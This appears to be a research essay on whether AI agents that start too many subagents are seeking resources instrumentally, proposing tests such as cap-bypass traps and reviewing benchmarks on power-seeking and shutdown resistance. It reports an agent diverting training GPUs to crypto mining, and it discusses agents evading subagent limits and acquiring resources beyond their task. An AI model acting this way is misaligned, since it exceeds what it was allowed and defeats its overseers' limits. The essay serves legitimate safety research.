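Spawning unnecessary subagents resembles collecting more keys than there are chests to open, so overspawning might seem to refute the argument that these agents don't seek resources for their own sake. I don't think it does, because an agent that misjudges how many chests there are will collect too many keys even if it has no interest in keys as such. But overspawning shows that a language model's common sense about how much effort a task needs is less reliable than that argument suggests.

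Changes in how developers train models are a bigger problem for the argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, but developers now use reinforcement learning on language agents too. Moonshot, for example, rewarded its orchestrator directly for starting subagents. Current agents can therefore pick up the sort of habit that the key-collecting agent did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that the model would not be told that its outputs control an agent, but current harnesses give it a list of tools and often instructions on delegation.

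A grid-world experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests something close to the prediction about keys. In one version, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it handled this reliably. In another, the experimenters removed the door but left the key, which still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour even though it was now useless. This is evidence against the claim that a language agent will reliably ignore a means it has no use for. It doesn't show that the agent valued keys, since the presence of a key may have suggested that it mattered.

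### The case for resource seeking, and its rival

The argument that overspawning is early evidence of resource seeking has three premises: extra agents are a resource because they bring computing power and labour, nobody asked for them, and they would help with almost any goal, from fixing software to checking a company's accounts. A model that gathers them unprompted is therefore doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and Bostrom's paperclip example shows that it could do so even when its task is small.

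The first premise does not distinguish spending resources from gaining them. A subagent uses tokens that the user is already paying for, reports and stops, which usually leaves the orchestrator with less budget. The run with about 199 agents used up its allowance before it produced an answer, and an agent that wanted resources to finish its task would have had a strong reason to avoid running out. The second premise is true of the fifty subagents in Anthropic's early Research system, but not of runs where users had turned on ultracode and asked for depth.

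The rival explanation is that the model starts too many agents because it misjudges how much effort a task needs, or because training or a prompt has given it a habit of delegating. This explanation involves no plan to gain resources. Overspawning alone does little to show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little it can decide. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model seeks resources. They expect such a model to overspawn with probability 0.9, and a model that merely judges effort badly to do so with probability 0.6. After seeing it overspawn, they should raise the 5% to

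(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a model is seeking resources, rather than judging effort poorly, at 5%. They then see it deliberately get round a limit on subagents, which they expect with probability 0.5 from a resource seeker and 0.01 from a poor judge of effort. This would raise their estimate from 5% to about 72%. Useful evidence therefore has to come from behaviour that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

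### Five tests

A usefulness test checks whether a model starts more subagents on tasks where they help more. If the model uses subagents as a means to its goal, it should start more where they help and none where they don't. If it has come to value delegation in itself, usefulness should have little effect on how many it starts. If it has poor judgement, it should start too many on some tasks and too few on others.

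In a price test, the experimenter tells the model what each subagent costs or instructs it to use fewer. A model that was misjudging effort should then use fewer, because a clear rule is easier to follow than a vague sense of proportion. A model that seeks resources might also cut back, if it takes the price into account or generally obeys its users, so a drop is only weak evidence against resource seeking. No drop is somewhat stronger evidence for it, though a model may also lose track of an instruction during a long run.

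A cap test is much more revealing. The harness enforces a limit that the model knows about, and the experimenter leaves a way to bypass it, such as a command that starts a separate session. A model that only misjudged the task should accept the limit and do the remaining work itself. A model that bypasses the limit to finish its task would be seeking resources in Bostrom's sense, even if the task was harmless. A call that the limit blocks doesn't count as a bypass.

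Another test is to give the model far more budget than it needs and see whether it finishes and stops, or keeps agents running, stores credit for later or tries to extend its access. Misjudging the effort a task requires can explain why a model uses too much compute on it, but not why it would hold on to resources after finishing.

Finally, a goals test repeats the experiment with unrelated goals. Instrumental convergence and a general habit would both produce the behaviour across many of them, so a positive result mainly rules out explanations specific to one kind of task. If a model overspawned only on coding tasks, that would count against convergence.

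### The tests applied to the cases

In two of the table's cases, from Codex and Antigravity, agents hit a limit. For single-agent runaway runs, the usefulness column refers to extra steps rather than extra subagents.

| Case | Did extra use track usefulness? | Did it fall with a price or instruction? | Did the agent get round a cap? | Did it keep resources beyond the task? | Did it happen across unrelated goals? |
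|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT and BabyAGI loops | No | Loops occurred despite a request for few steps | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, but BabyAGI's code repeats for any goal |
| Fifty subagents in Research | No | Yes, by Anthropic's account | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Overlapping semiconductor searches | Partly | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Endless searches for missing sources | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
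| Opus 4.6 subagents for text searches | No, by Anthropic's account | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Seventy agents for a "deep search" | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| 199 agents and no answer | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No, it used up its allowance | No evidence |
| 1.7 million tokens and no output | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
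| Summary loops in Cursor | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| 100 million tokens in a Cursor loop | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| CopilotKit's $22,000 day | No evidence | Only loosely, by CopilotKit's account | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Twenty-three subagents and $47,000 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
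| Codex at its limit of six | No evidence | No evidence | No, it stayed within the limit | No, it set out to close finished workers | No evidence |
| Antigravity after ten timeouts | No evidence | No evidence | No, the main agent took over the work | No evidence | No evidence |

Of the 70 cells, 54 contain no evidence. The cap and leftover tests would be the most informative, but they have only two entries each. All four entries favour the ordinary explanation, but only slightly, because nobody designed these runs to tempt an agent to evade a limit. But users tend to publicise strange behaviour, so if agents often evaded their limits, some of these reports would probably mention it.

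The usefulness column has the most entries, and in most of them the extra work added little or nothing. This is evidence against the idea that the model calculates how many agents would best serve its goal, but not against the idea that it has learned to delegate for its own sake. CopilotKit's case most suggests resource seeking, because the model apparently gave little weight to a written instruction. But that instruction was about keeping subagents small, and CopilotKit's diagnosis is tentative.

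Ding and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence on usefulness than any of the user reports. Most of the models they tested delegated more often when the task called for it, but they also made the errors we would expect from poor judgement, sometimes delegating unnecessarily and sometimes failing to delegate when they should have.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also delegated unnecessarily far more often when the harness offered specialist subagents instead of general-purpose ones. A subagent called a financial analyst provides no more computing power than a general-purpose one, so if the model had been seeking computing power, the labels should have made much less difference.

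Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that ROME, an agent trained by a team affiliated with Alibaba, diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training, although this was neither part of its task nor needed for it. Misjudging how much effort a task needs can't explain using resources for something outside the task. The incident is therefore much better evidence of resource seeking than any overspawning case, although it doesn't establish whether the agent had any plan for the proceeds.

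### Resource use without a plan

Someone who suspects resource seeking could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't require an explicit plan. Training that doesn't penalize a model for starting agents could give it a habit of starting many, just as the shield-collecting agent learned to pick up shields. The model would then use more resources as developers gave it access to more, without reasoning that resources are useful.

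GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior looks the most like resource seeking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, it delegated almost every time, whether or not the task needed subagents. This seems more like a learned habit than a calculated choice, though the examples of delegation in the prompt could also explain it.

The reply is also right that the harm need not depend on the motive. Fifty unnecessary subagents cost the user the same whether the model valued having them or misread the question, and thousands could overload a shared service either way. But the motive affects which remedies will keep working. A limit on subagents is enough if the model stays within it. If the model tries to get around the limit, the developer also has to secure every other route to computing power. As models get better at judging how much effort a task needs, miscalibrated ones should waste less, but one that seeks resources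 could become more effective at getting them.

Some agents delegate too little, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to seek resources. Moonshot had to give its orchestrator a bonus to stop it from reverting to doing everything itself. Anthropic's early Research agents searched one step at a time until the developers told them to work in parallel. Anthropic also described Opus 4.7 as starting fewer subagents by default than the model before it. MiniMax M3 rarely delegated even when the task supposedly called for it. If using more agents were a natural consequence of pursuing goals, developers would not have to teach it, and a newer model should not do less of it.

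A defender of the thesis could answer that these models are not yet capable enough to see how useful extra agents would be. This is consistent with Bostrom, who expects the tendency to grow with intelligence. But it weakens the original argument. If models at this level don't understand the general value of extra agents, that understanding can't explain why models at the same level overspawn.

Under-delegation is a weaker objection to a learned habit, because developers reward different behaviour and one model may learn to use a lot of compute while another learns to work alone. The habit could become dangerous if it spread from using the resources a harness provides to obtaining resources it doesn't provide. None of the overspawning cases shows this, and the cap and leftover tests would be needed to find out whether it happens.

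### Experiments on instrumental behaviour

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests directly for resource seeking and related behaviour, using a set of 76 written scenarios called InstrumentalEval. The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, deception and, most relevant here, a model running copies of itself. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as positive.

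They tested 16 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from successive stages of training. The last stage rewarded the model for passing automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 | 38.2% |
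| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning did not steadily increase the behaviour. Between the first snapshot and the last, 13 scenarios changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at its first and last stages.

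The peak is less certain. A second judge model scored the same responses and agreed with the first on 88.2% of those from the final snapshot, but on only 55.3% of those from step 200, little better than a coin toss. Reinforcement learning also often lengthens a model's reasoning, so the limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have cut off some later responses before they reached a plan. That would lower the final rate without any change in the model's tendencies.

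Some of the scenarios are also leading. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend and asks it to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that describes a covert step is partly doing what the prompt asked. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and two other features of the prompts together explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and removing a simple effect of harmful wording left the overall decline unchanged.

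For overspawning, the larger limitation is that the model wrote about imaginary situations and had no agents to start. Alparslan and colleagues also don't break the results down by type of behaviour, so there is no separate rate for the scenarios about running copies. The training rewarded correct answers to problems where extra resources would have helped little. The results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase instrumental behaviour, but the study didn't test what happens when training rewards a model for using dozens of subagents on hard tasks.

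*SysAdmin* (2026) gave models system administration tasks and looked for several kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring resources and increasing their own autonomy. Each model did ten tasks under each of four conditions, ten times over, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks across what were apparently seven models. The models showed limited power-seeking under all conditions. When the experimenters explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, their method readily detected it, so the method probably does not miss obvious cases. It might still miss subtle ones, and a routine administration task may offer little reason to acquire anything.

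*Instrumental Choices* (2026) addresses the problem of leading prompts by placing agents at a command line among realistic files, company policies, logs and local services, with little in the prompt to nudge them towards misbehaviour. The benchmark focuses on resistance to shutdown and resource acquisition, with 168 samples per model. A similar set-up would suit orchestrators. The policy file could limit a job to four subagents while the command line offered a way to start more. Experimenters could then count how many agents each model started, by which route, and how many were still running after the job ended.
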